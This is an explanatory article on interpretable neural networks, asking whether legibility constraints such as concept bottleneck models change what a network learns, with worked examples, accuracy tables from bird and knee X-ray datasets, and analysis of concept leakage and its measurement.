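# Does imposing legible structure on a neural network change what it learns?

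## What imposed structure is, and four ways it could change a network

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer consists of units, which take numbers from the layer before, multiply each by a weight, add up the products and pass on some function of the total. In most networks, no unit has an assigned meaning. Some researchers build networks so that a person can read at least part of the computation. Some route the prediction through a layer of named properties, such as "black wings", or through a comparison with stored examples. Others allow only a few units to be active at a time, or remove most of the connections between units. A part of a network is legible if a person can state correctly what it represents and predict what changing it will do.

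Such restrictions might change what a network learns, or they might only make the same learning easier to inspect.

### Training, loss and representations

People design the layout of a network, but training sets the weights. Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how bad the network's outputs are on a set of examples. For a language model that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, the usual loss over a text of N tokens is

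$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x^i \mid x^{<i}),$$

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 for the right token adds 0.69 to the sum, and a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.11. A procedure called gradient descent works out, for every weight, which small change would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this over many batches of examples. Nothing in the procedure refers to concepts or reasons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, put it this way: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

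Fine-tuning is further training that starts from the weights earlier training produced, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. It can change any weight that isn't held fixed.

The network internally encodes each input as a pattern of numbers called a representation. In a transformer, the kind of network behind current chatbots, every token has a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. A final layer turns this list into a score, or logit, for each candidate next token. A dense model is an ordinary network trained without any constraint added for legibility.

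Dense models are often hard to read unit by unit, because single units respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has units by letting the features share units. A feature is a pattern in the representation that corresponds to some property of the input. Two units span a plane, which has room for only two perpendicular directions, yet three features fit if their directions lie 120 degrees apart. Later layers can tell which feature is present when there is only one, but two features present at once interfere with each other. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a great many directions can be nearly perpendicular, so the interference shrinks. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, because units with mixed meanings can also arise in networks that have enough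 units to give every feature its own.

### Explaining afterwards and building in

Post-hoc interpretability is the attempt to explain a network after it has been trained. A typical tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the first one's representations as short lists of active features. The original model runs the same with or without the autoencoder. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to distinguish post-hoc from intrinsic interpretability. It counts a design as intrinsically interpretable if the readable parts lie on the path to the output, so that modifying them directly changes what the model produces.

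The case for building structure into a network starts from doubts about interpreting it after training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders that start from different random numbers find different features in the same model, and that autoencoders with random components have matched fully trained ones on some standard tests. Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which builds concept-based language models, so they have a stake in the comparison. Post-hoc experiments that alter a dense model's own components and record the effect give firmer evidence, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, but the findings are so fine-grained that it is hard to assemble them into an account of the whole model.

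How a constraint acts depends on where it enters training. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, pose the general problem, in shortened notation, as

$$\min_{f}\; L(f) + C\,P(f) \quad \text{with } f \in S.$$

Here f is the network, L(f) is its average loss on the training examples, P(f) is a penalty for being hard to read, and C sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for a lower penalty. S is the set of networks the designer permits, and requiring f to belong to S is a hard limit. For example, if the designer fixes most weights at zero, training can never use those connections. The penalty is softer. A designer might add a term to the loss that grows with each active unit, but training will still activate a unit if the gain in accuracy outweighs the increase in the penalty.

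*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between a hard limit and a penalty with a classifier that recognises apples from two concepts, roundness and size. Under a hard limit, the last step receives only those two numbers, so changing the background of the picture cannot change the answer unless it changes one of them. Under a penalty, the last step can use any information, but the loss rises whenever the answer changes while roundness and size stay the same. In the paper's controlled experiments, properties encouraged by the loss held only approximately and only on inputs like the training data, while properties built into the architecture held on every input.

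Roundness and size are rarely enough to recognise an apple, so many designs add a side channel, a path by which unlabelled information, such as texture, might reach the output alongside the legible part. But texture may predict apples more easily than the two concepts do. If so, the side channel fits the data quickly, the loss falls, and the concept path stops learning. Barbiero and colleagues measured something similar in small language models with 623 concepts, trained on simple children's stories. An unrestricted side channel cut the average effect of editing a concept to about a third of its value in a model with no side channel. They recovered much of the effect by training the concept path on its own loss and blocking the side channel from influencing it. A concept layer in a network's diagram is therefore weak evidence about how much of the prediction goes through that layer.

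### Structural guarantee and learned correspondence

Most designs combine something the architecture fixes with something training has to supply, and it is easy to credit the second with the certainty of the first. Take a language model whose score for each next word is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts plus a remainder:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y).$$

Suppose the unit labelled "sports" has the value 0.8 on some sentence, and its weight into the score for the word "goal" is 2. The unit contributes 1.6 to the score, so setting it to zero while leaving the other terms alone lowers the score by exactly 1.6. This is a structural guarantee, because zeroing a unit removes exactly its contribution whatever the weights are, even before training.

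Unlike the sum, the label "sports" fits only because training on labelled text raised the unit's activation on passages about sports. This is a learned correspondence, a match between a part and its label that training produced and later training can undo. Madsen and colleagues describe how it can fail when a unit encodes hidden information about gender along with sports. The sum is still exact and the predicted drop of 1.6 is still right, but the label no longer describes everything the unit encodes. This fault is called leakage. Fine-tuning could go further and turn the unit into a detector for finance, and the sum would still be exact.

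Barbiero and colleagues compared several dozen methods and found none that builds the meaning of concepts into the architecture. The methods assume that meaning, train for it or repair it afterwards. The concept labels can also be poor, since researchers often have another AI model write them. Barbiero and colleagues tested three vision-language models of the kind used for labelling on copies of one handwritten digit in increasingly strong red. The models disagreed with one another in most comparisons, and their rankings were far from the true order. With two of them, Moondream2 and Qwen2, swapping the positions of the two images being compared could change which one the model picked as redder.

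### Four senses of "changes what it learns"

A constrained model could differ from a dense model trained on the same data in four ways. It could keep different information, store the same information in a different place or form, compute its answers by a different algorithm, or behave differently on new inputs. Each of these needs its own measurement, and a network can change in one respect without changing in another.

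Information is the easiest to reason about on paper. The mutual information I(Y;Z) says how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about Y. If Z is the input to a strict concept layer, C the concepts computed from it, and Ŷ the prediction computed from the concepts, then

$$I(Y;\hat{Y}) \le I(Y;C) \le I(Y;Z),$$

because processing cannot create information about the answer. If an apple and a tennis ball are equally round and equally large, nothing downstream of those two numbers can separate them, however long training lasts.

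Estimating such quantities for thousands of continuous units is difficult, so researchers mostly use probes. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, trained to predict a property from the network's frozen representation. High accuracy shows that the property can be decoded, but not that the network uses it, and Madsen and colleagues point to studies in which probes did well even on randomised representations. Moondream2 is an example of a model that contained information its answers didn't use. Barbiero and colleagues bypassed those answers, matched the model's internal image representations to reference images ordered by redness, and recovered the correct order perfectly.

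Form is a separate matter. If every layer of a network is invertible, each layer keeps all the information in the input, and an information measure rates them all alike even though the layers may look nothing like each other. This is one reason why Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, rejected mutual information for comparing representations. Nor can one compare two networks unit by unit, because unit 12 in one has no natural counterpart in the other. Their alternative, centered kernel alignment or CKA, is now among the most widely used measures of its kind, according to the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025). One runs the same examples through both networks and records, for each network separately, how similar it makes every pair of examples. CKA then scores how well the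 two sets of similarities agree. With X and Y as tables of activations, one row per example and each column centred on zero, the common linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \,\lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F},$$

where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Architecture alone can leave a mark on it. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), networks trained on the same tasks fell into clusters by architecture.

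CKA ignores rotations by design, which limits its use for questions about legibility. Suppose one network has a unit for roundness r and a unit for size s, and another has two units that hold (r + s)/√2 and (r − s)/√2. CKA between them is exactly 1, yet a person can read only the first network's units. CKA can also be low when the difference between two networks hardly matters. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that moving a single example far enough away from the rest can push the score close to zero on a large dataset. The next layer's output may not change at all, if its weights ignore that direction. They also raised and lowered CKA at will in working networks with hardly any change in what the networks did. A low score between a dense and a constrained model is therefore little more than a reason to look closer.

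Researchers look for circuits to find out which algorithm a network computes. A circuit is a subset of units and connections that carries out one behaviour, such as comparing two numbers. Researchers usually check a circuit by testing whether it alone reproduces the full model's performance on relevant inputs. Two networks can run the same algorithm on different representations, and a single network sometimes contains several mechanisms for the same job. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) hypothesizes that ordinary training tends to split one concept into redundant pieces, each used in different contexts. If that is right, a constraint that forces the network to reuse one piece across contexts would change the algorithm even if every output stayed the same. Circuits are incomplete evidence, however, because an analysis may find one pathway that matters and miss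 others that do the same work.

Behaviour on new inputs is what users eventually notice, but ordinary test scores reveal little about it because test examples normally come from the same source as the training examples. Informative tests either shift the data, for instance by putting familiar objects on unfamiliar backgrounds, or intervene on the network by setting an internal value by hand and observing how the output changes. Madsen and colleagues require the explanation to predict the size of that change before anyone runs the altered network, as the sum above predicts 1.6. They also require the altered state to resemble something the network encountered in training. Otherwise the test measures how the network extrapolates, which may have little to do with the part being studied.

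### Many networks fit the same data

All four comparisons face a complication: two dense models can differ from each other as well. The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many equally good models for one dataset the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a killing. The Rashomon set collects those models. In the notation of *Can we Agree?* (2023), if f* is the best model in a class F and L is the loss,

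$$R = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon \,\}.$$

In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) give an example of models reaching similar accuracy in different ways. Seven kinds of model, including an eight-layer neural network, predicted loan defaults from 23 variables in a credit dataset, with accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8%. Scrambling an external risk score raised the loss of boosted decision trees by 18% and that of logistic regression by 2%. Scrambling the share of revolving credit in use raised the loss of logistic regression by 23% but did not affect an additive risk model. A seven-leaf decision tree, whose predictions depend entirely on combinations of variables, scored about 72%, as did a model that adds up one score per variable and uses no combinations.

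Rudin and colleagues also explain why a large Rashomon set should contain simple models. Suppose every complex model has a simple one within a small distance δ, measured by how much their outputs differ. If we pick good models that lie at least 2δ apart and well inside the Rashomon set, each has its own simple neighbour, which is also in the set. A larger set has room for more of these models, so it must contain more simple ones. The argument depends on the assumption that every complex model has a simple one nearby, which is reasonable for tables of meaningful variables with noisy outcomes. It is much less clear that every good dense network for images or text has a legible one close to it, and researchers disagree about whether legibility must reduce accuracy there.

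If some networks in the Rashomon set satisfy a constraint, the constraint selects among good solutions, and the resulting network may differ from a dense one no more than two dense ones differ from each other. A claim that structure changed the learning should therefore be tested by comparing the constrained network with several dense ones trained from different starting points. If no network in the set satisfies the constraint, as when a network must tell apples from tennis balls using only roundness and size, accuracy has to fall. But accuracy can also fall because training failed to find a good legible network that does exist. Rudin and colleagues noted in 2021 that constrained training problems can be much harder to solve.

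## How concept bottlenecks work in image classifiers

A concept bottleneck model first scores named concepts, such as "black wings" for a bird, and then predicts the label using only those scores. Researchers built early versions for faces and animals in 2009, but networks that predicted labels directly from pixels soon outperformed them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived the idea with a simple method for turning an ordinary image network into a bottleneck model.

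### From a photograph to a species

One part of the model, g, turns an image x into k concept scores. The other part, f, turns the scores into a prediction:

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)).$$

Koh and colleagues made g by resizing one layer of an existing network to have one unit per concept, and adding a loss that pushes each unit towards its concept's label. Training therefore needs images in which people have labelled the concepts. At test time the model predicts the concepts itself.

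Suppose the input is a photograph of a raven. In the bird model, g is an image network called Inception-v3 that outputs 112 logits, one per concept. The sigmoid function, σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), converts each logit ℓ into a probability. If the logits are 3 for "black wings" and −1 for "large", the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.27, so the model correctly predicts black wings but incorrectly predicts that the raven is not large.

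The bird model's f is a single linear layer. For each of 200 species, it multiplies every logit by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose the logit for "large" is −1, with a weight of 1.5 for raven and −0.5 for crow, and the other 111 concepts contribute 4 to the raven's score and 5 to the crow's. The raven then scores 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 and the crow 5 + 0.5 = 5.5, so the model answers "crow". The 112 logits are f's only input, so we can trace the mistake to the size unit. If someone changes its logit to 2, the raven scores 7 and the crow 4, and the answer becomes "raven".

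### Two losses and three ways to train

The concept loss measures how far the concept scores are from their labels, and the task loss measures how wrong the final answer is. For the raven, the error on size adds −log 0.27, or about 1.3, to the concept loss. The task loss is about 3.0, because the raven scores 2.5 and another species scores 5.5, which gives the raven a probability of only 5% if all other species score much lower.

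Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using the two losses:

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, f to the true concept values. While f is learning about ravens, its input for "large" is always 1, even on photographs where g would miss it.
- Sequential training fits g first, then trains f on g's predictions. If the size unit is unreliable, f can learn to give it less weight.
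- Joint training fits both parts at once, so the task loss also changes g.

Joint training minimises

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big) \Big],$$

where y is the correct answer, c holds the concept labels, and λ sets how much the concepts matter. As λ goes to zero, the model becomes an ordinary network that ignores the concept labels. As λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 0.01 for birds. At that setting the raven's wrong size adds about 0.013 to the total loss, next to 3.0 for the wrong species (leaving aside the extra weight they gave to rare concepts). Joint training can therefore bend a concept score away from its label if that helps to identify the species, which is one source of leakage.

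### Accuracy on birds and knees

The bird dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Each photograph has one crowdworker's description, and these descriptions are noisy because one worker may call a belly red that another would call reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species and gave all its photographs the same concept labels. They kept the 112 concepts present in at least ten species.

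The other dataset has 36,369 knee X-rays from 4,172 patients. The task is to grade the severity of osteoarthritis on a four-level scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Here each X-ray has its own concept labels. Radiologists use these features to assign the grade, so the concepts come close to defining the grade.

For comparison, Koh and colleagues trained a standard network without concept labels and a multitask network that learned to predict the concepts but did not have to use those predictions to produce its answer. Knee errors are root mean square errors, which are roughly the typical difference between the predicted and true values.

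| Model | Species error | Concept error, birds | Severity error, knees | Concept error, knees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Standard | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) |
| Multitask | 16.2% | – | 0.425 | – |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the knee task. On the bird task, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points for the joint model and by more than 6 for the other two. The multitask network is a fairer comparison than the standard network because it was trained with the same concept labels. It beat the joint bottleneck model by 3.7 points on birds and performed about as well on knees. The bottleneck models' advantage over the standard network on knees therefore probably comes more from the extra labels than from the bottleneck itself.

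Extra labels can help a great deal when data are scarce. On knees, a sequential bottleneck trained on a quarter of the data matched the standard network trained on all of it. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from linear regression. Let d be the number of input dimensions, and let r be the concepts' share of the noise: the variance of the noise in the concepts, divided by the sum of that variance and the target's. With unlimited data, the independent bottleneck's excess error, relative to the standard model's, is at most

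$$r + (1 - r)\,\frac{k}{d}.$$

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input dimensions and noise variance nine times as large in the target as in the concepts, r is 0.1 and the limit is about 0.11. The calculation assumes that the concepts contain all the information in the input about the target, which is plausible for knees but much less so for birds.

Concept training changed what the network represented, making bird concepts easier to read out. Linear probes on the standard network got 9.3% of the concepts wrong, against 3.4% or less for the bottleneck's own units. The F1 score, which penalises both missed concepts and false alarms, was 0.77 for the probes and 0.92 for the bottleneck. The standard network may still have encoded the information in a more complicated form that a linear probe can miss.

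### Correcting a concept by hand

In the knee task, an intervention replaces the predicted value of a concept with the radiologist's value, and f recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues always started with the concept whose correction had helped most on separate validation data. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the severity error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, as expected, since its f had learned from true values. A joint model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when it received the true concepts. Koh and colleagues could not explain why corrections also helped less when f was linear, even though the linear and non-linear models had been about equally accurate beforehand.

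Birds are harder, because in the sequential and joint models f takes logits as its input. The true value of "large" is 1, but no finite logit gives a probability of exactly 1:

$$\sigma^{-1}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p} \to \infty \quad \text{as } p \to 1.$$

Koh and colleagues instead looked at the logits each unit produced on the training images. They set a concept's logit to the 95th percentile of those values to mark it as present, and to the 5th percentile to mark it as absent. In the raven example, the corrected value of 2 would be right if the "large" unit produced a lower logit on 95% of the training photographs. They corrected related concepts, such as all the wing colours, together as a group, and picked the groups in random order. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups.

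A weakness of this rule is that the value it sets depends on how common the concept is. The rarest concepts occur in ten of the 200 species, or about 5% of photographs. If the unit ranks photographs perfectly, the 95th percentile for such a concept lies at the border between photographs with the concept and photographs without it, so the "corrected" unit is barely positive. For a concept present in half of the photographs, the same rule sets a value that only the top tenth of positive examples reach.

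Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, raise a more basic objection. Knowing that a bird has black wings does not determine the logit, because training never specifies which logits should go with that concept. Two black-winged birds might have logits of 1 and 5, and f may have learned to treat them differently. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of a logit z given its concept c is

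$$p(z \mid c) = \frac{p(c \mid z)\,p(z)}{p(c)},$$

so it depends on how the unit's logits are distributed overall, p(z). A single percentile is a poor substitute for that distribution, especially when the logits form two separate clusters.

Koh and colleagues called the rule ad hoc. When they trained a joint model whose f received probabilities, so that a correction could set a concept to 0 or 1, corrections worked better, but the species error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. Almudévar and colleagues later found that correcting many concepts could increase the error of ordinary bottleneck models. They attribute this to leakage, in which a unit encodes information beyond its concept, so correcting the unit overwrites that information too.

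The bird results probably overstate how much corrections help, because the "true" concepts are assigned by species, not by photograph. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, point out that each species has a unique list of 112 labels, so a complete set of corrections identifies the species. They also found that the species labels agreed with the original descriptions of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. Some labelled parts are not visible in the photographs. For a study with human participants, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) had to exclude photographs in which the bird faced away or something hid its chest. The knee results are better evidence that corrections help, although they too assume that the person making the correction is right.

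### Changing the background

Koh and colleagues tested whether the bottleneck changes behaviour on unfamiliar inputs by cutting the birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. During training, each species always appeared against one randomly assigned type of scene, so a network could identify the species from the background alone. For the test, they reshuffled the scenes, so a cuckoo that had always appeared on a forest path might now appear in a coffee shop.

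The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent bottlenecks and 49.6% for the sequential one. This gap is much larger than the variation between repeated training runs of the same model, which was less than two points. The likely reason for the gap is that many species share a concept such as "black wings" but each has a different background, so even a background that perfectly identifies the species is a poor predictor of any single concept.

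The models had thus learned to behave differently in a useful way. But the bottlenecks still got nearly half of the images wrong, and their concept error was about 7%, twice what it had been on ordinary photographs. The test also left out the multitask network, so we can't tell whether the improvement came from the bottleneck or just from learning the concepts. Koh and colleagues don't expect every set of concepts to protect against every change. If a concept had been correlated with the background, as "webbed feet" might be with water, the bottleneck could still have relied on the background.

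### What the variants change

The model described so far is a soft bottleneck, since f receives continuous scores. A hard bottleneck first rounds each concept to 0 or 1, so f can no longer use the difference between a weak and a strong "black wings" score. Rounding also makes interventions simple, since a corrected concept takes the same form as a predicted one.

Both kinds usually predict each concept separately, so correcting one leaves the others unchanged, even though a bird with a black crown, for example, usually has a black throat too. Autoregressive bottlenecks instead predict concepts one after another, using the earlier predictions to make the later ones. Stochastic bottlenecks model the correlations between concept logits. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) assumes hidden appearance types, such as "black all over", each with its own typical concepts. When a user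 corrects a concept, the model gives more weight to the types that fit the correction and updates the other concepts accordingly. After five corrections, Park's model reached 96.9% accuracy on birds, compared with 87.5% for a stochastic bottleneck and 76.8% for a hard one. However, these figures rely on species-level labels, which make each correction unusually informative.

Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Concept Embedding Models*, relax the limit of one number per concept. For each concept the network computes two vectors from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the predicted probability p:

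$$\hat{c} = p\,\hat{c}^{+} + (1-p)\,\hat{c}^{-}.$$

The final layer takes the mixed vectors as input. If p is 0.1 but an expert knows that the concept is present, the expert can set p to 1, which replaces the mixture with the "present" vector. Training includes random corrections like this so that the final layer learns to respond to them. But both vectors depend on the whole image, and their contents can't be determined from p alone.

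Hybrid models keep one number per concept and add unlabelled units as a side channel. They are most useful when the list of concepts is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained bird classifiers with only 22 labelled concepts. An independent bottleneck reached 47.6% accuracy, and a hybrid with 500 extra units reached 73.3%. Correcting a concept normally has little effect on a large hybrid's prediction, because f can rely on the unlabelled units instead. Espinosa Zarlenga fixed this by adding a loss that penalises wrong predictions made with every labelled concept set to its true value. The hybrid then responded well to corrections. For each species, an average of 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted units were also among the independent model's top five, about as many as two independent models share with each other. Without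 the extra loss, the overlap was 2.0. The hybrid had evidently learned to use the labelled concepts much as the independent model does, while also using information from the unlabelled units.

### Concepts without human labels

Label-free models drop the need for people to label concepts. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, built theirs in four steps:

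1. They asked the language model GPT-3 for the important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. They then removed long phrases, near-duplicates and concepts too close to a class name.
2. They ran the training images through an existing image network and through CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text.
3. They trained a linear layer on the image network's features so that each unit rose and fell with CLIP's score for one concept, and dropped the units that matched poorly.
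4. They trained a final layer with only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a concept bottleneck model with 4,505 concepts reached 72.0% accuracy. The original network reached 76.1%, and the original network with an equally sparse final layer reached 74.4%. The sparse final layer therefore accounted for 1.7 points of the 4.1-point loss, and the concepts for the other 2.4.

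Accuracy reveals very little about these particular concepts, however. If W_c is the concept layer, W_F the final layer and h(x) the image network's features, then

$$W_F W_c\, h(x) = W h(x), \quad \text{where } W = W_F W_c.$$

Two linear layers in a row can compute only what a single linear layer can. With enough concepts, the final layer can undo the concept layer and use the original features, whatever the concepts are called. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) showed this by replacing the concepts with random strings of letters, and separately with terms from Roman law. Both models still scored above 85% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

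When Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear step to the concept layer, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points, so the choice of concepts now mattered. With relevant concepts and an older image network, their model scored 85.5%, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier on the same features. With a stronger image network and a different vision-language model to score the concepts, the gap shrank to half a point (96.1% compared with 96.6%). They have not yet established how much these more accurate models use information that the named concepts don't describe.

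### Recent accuracy comparisons

The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly in two recent sets of experiments comparing the variants that use labelled concepts. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and AI models generated the concept labels. The two sources used different set-ups, so only figures from the same source are comparable. Park took the autoregressive results from earlier work.

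| Model | Birds (Almudévar and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 (Almudévar and colleagues) | Birds (Park) | CIFAR-10 (Park) | CIFAR-100 (Park) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 77.4 | 72.1 | – | – | – |
| Soft bottleneck | 77.6 | 73.8 | 67.5 | 69.6 | 39.3 |
| Hard bottleneck | – | – | 67.3 | 68.8 | 38.0 |
| Autoregressive | 75.5 | 68.9 | 69.2 | 68.9 | – |
| Stochastic | 73.5 | 62.3 | 69.9 | 70.9 | 38.2 |
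| Latent-class | – | – | 72.4 | 71.5 | 40.0 |
| Concept embeddings | 77.5 | 73.1 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 42.4 |

Soft bottlenecks and concept embeddings match or beat the dense network, which is surprising because Almudévar and colleagues gave them fewer than half of the available concepts. To estimate how accurately a classifier could identify species from the full set of 112 bird concepts, Saralajew and colleagues trained several classifiers on only the human descriptions of each photograph. The best was right 37.5% of the time. That isn't a strict limit, since the descriptions contain mistakes and a network can detect shades of a property that a yes-or-no label leaves out. But in the same study, a joint bottleneck reached 72.6% when trained with species-level labels and 58.2% with labels for individual photographs.

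The mismatch is starker on MPI3D, a dataset of objects on a robot arm. Almudévar and colleagues tested how well models could identify an object's shape through concepts that contain almost no information about shape. The autoregressive and stochastic bottlenecks, which pass on only binary concepts, got 24.2% right, while the soft bottleneck got 99.9% right.

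## What a concept layer encodes besides its concepts

The soft bottleneck's 99.9% accuracy on object shapes must come from leakage. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as

$$I(Y;\hat{C}\mid C) = H(Y\mid C) - H(Y\mid \hat{C}, C).$$

Y is the correct answer, C is the true concept labels, and Ĉ is the concept layer's output. H(Y | C) is the uncertainty about the answer left after seeing the labels, and H(Y | Ĉ, C) is the uncertainty left after also seeing the layer's output.

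Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of handwritten 3s and 4s, the task is to tell odd digits from even ones, and the only concept is "is a 3 or a 4". The concept label is "yes" for every image, so it gives no information about parity, and one bit of uncertainty remains. Now suppose the concept unit outputs 0.9 for every 3 and 0.8 for every 4. Both values count as "yes", so concept accuracy is 100%. But a final layer that predicts "odd" whenever the score is above 0.85 is always right. The score therefore removes all the uncertainty about parity, and the leakage is one bit.

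Leakage like this also spoils corrections. If a person looks at a 4, sees that the concept is present and raises its score from 0.8 to 1, the model's answer changes from even to odd, although the new score is correct.

Joint training encourages such gaps unless the concept loss has a very large weight. Lowering the score on the 4s from 0.9 to 0.8 adds about 0.12 to the concept loss on those images, whereas guessing the parity gives a loss of 0.69 on every image.

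### The first evidence

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained bottleneck models for the knee X-rays with only one of the ten concepts at a time. They compared each with a classifier that received the radiologist's value for the same concept. The classifier's error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint bottleneck model's error ranged from 0.44 to 0.50, nearly as low as the 0.42 it reached with all ten concepts.

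Sequential models, whose concept part receives no signal from the task, came much closer to the classifier. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that the joint loss was the cause. But their sequential models matched or slightly beat the classifier on all ten concepts, which suggests that separate training did not remove all the leakage.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, confirmed this with a more extreme test. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, half odd and half even, and trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Every label was therefore "no", so the labels contained no information about parity. They then froze this network and trained a second one to predict parity from the first network's two scores. The second network was right 69% of the time, compared with the 50% possible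 from the true labels.

The scores differed slightly from image to image even though the labels didn't. The score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with position along the main direction in which the images vary, and that position is enough to predict parity with 86% accuracy. Training didn't reward the concept network for encoding parity, but the network encoded something about the general look of each digit, which the second network used to predict parity.

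Independent training produces the same scores, with the same extra information in them, but its final layer never learns to exploit it.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested two remedies. One was to add a free unit, not tied to any label, to hold the information that the labelled concepts miss. They built a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, in which the answer is "yes" if at least two are present, and labelled only two of them. Someone who knows only those two labels can answer with certainty when they agree and has to guess when they differ. This gives an AUC of 0.875, where AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. A joint model with only the two labelled units reached 0.999, so those units also encoded the third concept. When a free unit was added, it didn't reliably learn the third concept, and it sometimes contained information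 about the other two.

The other remedy was to force the units to be uncorrelated. But a quantity can still determine another that it is uncorrelated with. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² are uncorrelated, even though x determines x². In a digit task, Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict every concept from every part of the decorrelated representation. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) instead switched off random units and averaged over several passes. On a parity task this lowered accuracy only from 67.3% to 64.9%, so most of the leakage remained.

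### Which parts of the picture a score depends on

Leakage concerns what a score contains, which is a separate question from whether the score comes from the right part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a given score. For "wing pattern", the maps covered the whole bird in both the independent and joint models. For "leg colour", they missed the leg. Margeloiu and colleagues warned that saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept layers, so the maps are suggestive at best.

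Saralajew and colleagues got firmer evidence by replacing the usual image network with one in which each concept score depends on a single small patch of the photograph. They then trained a probe to identify the species from the concept scores. The probe was right 72% of the time with the usual network and 43% with the patch network. The second figure is not far above the 37.5% that human descriptions of the individual photographs support. Most of the species information in the usual network's scores had therefore come from outside any one patch. Training the concepts jointly with the task raised the probe's accuracy again and lowered concept accuracy.

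However, the small patches weren't always in the right place. When all birds of a species shared the same concept labels, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts often relied on the bird's head. The head can help predict these labels because it may reveal the species. Saralajew and colleagues also covered up the relevant body parts in photographs given to a concept embedding model, and its scores barely changed.

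A score like this can be correct and still cause problems. If the "curved beak" unit tracks the species, the final layer learns to use its score as evidence about the species. A person who corrects the score after looking at the beak is then supplying a different kind of information from what the final layer learned to use.

### Measuring leakage, and what the measures miss

Makonnen and colleagues estimate leakage with two classifiers that predict the answer, one from the true concept labels and the other from those labels plus the concept layer's output. The estimate is the difference between the classifiers' average losses. On synthetic data where they controlled the true amount of leakage, the estimate generally rose and fell with it. However, the estimate was sometimes negative, which true leakage cannot be. It also depended on the kind of classifier, and boosted decision trees were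 the most reliable.

On the standard bird dataset, the 112 concept labels identify the species, so H(Y | C) is zero and leakage under this definition is also zero, whatever the concept layer encodes. The definition therefore cannot detect a unit that infers the wing colour from the head.

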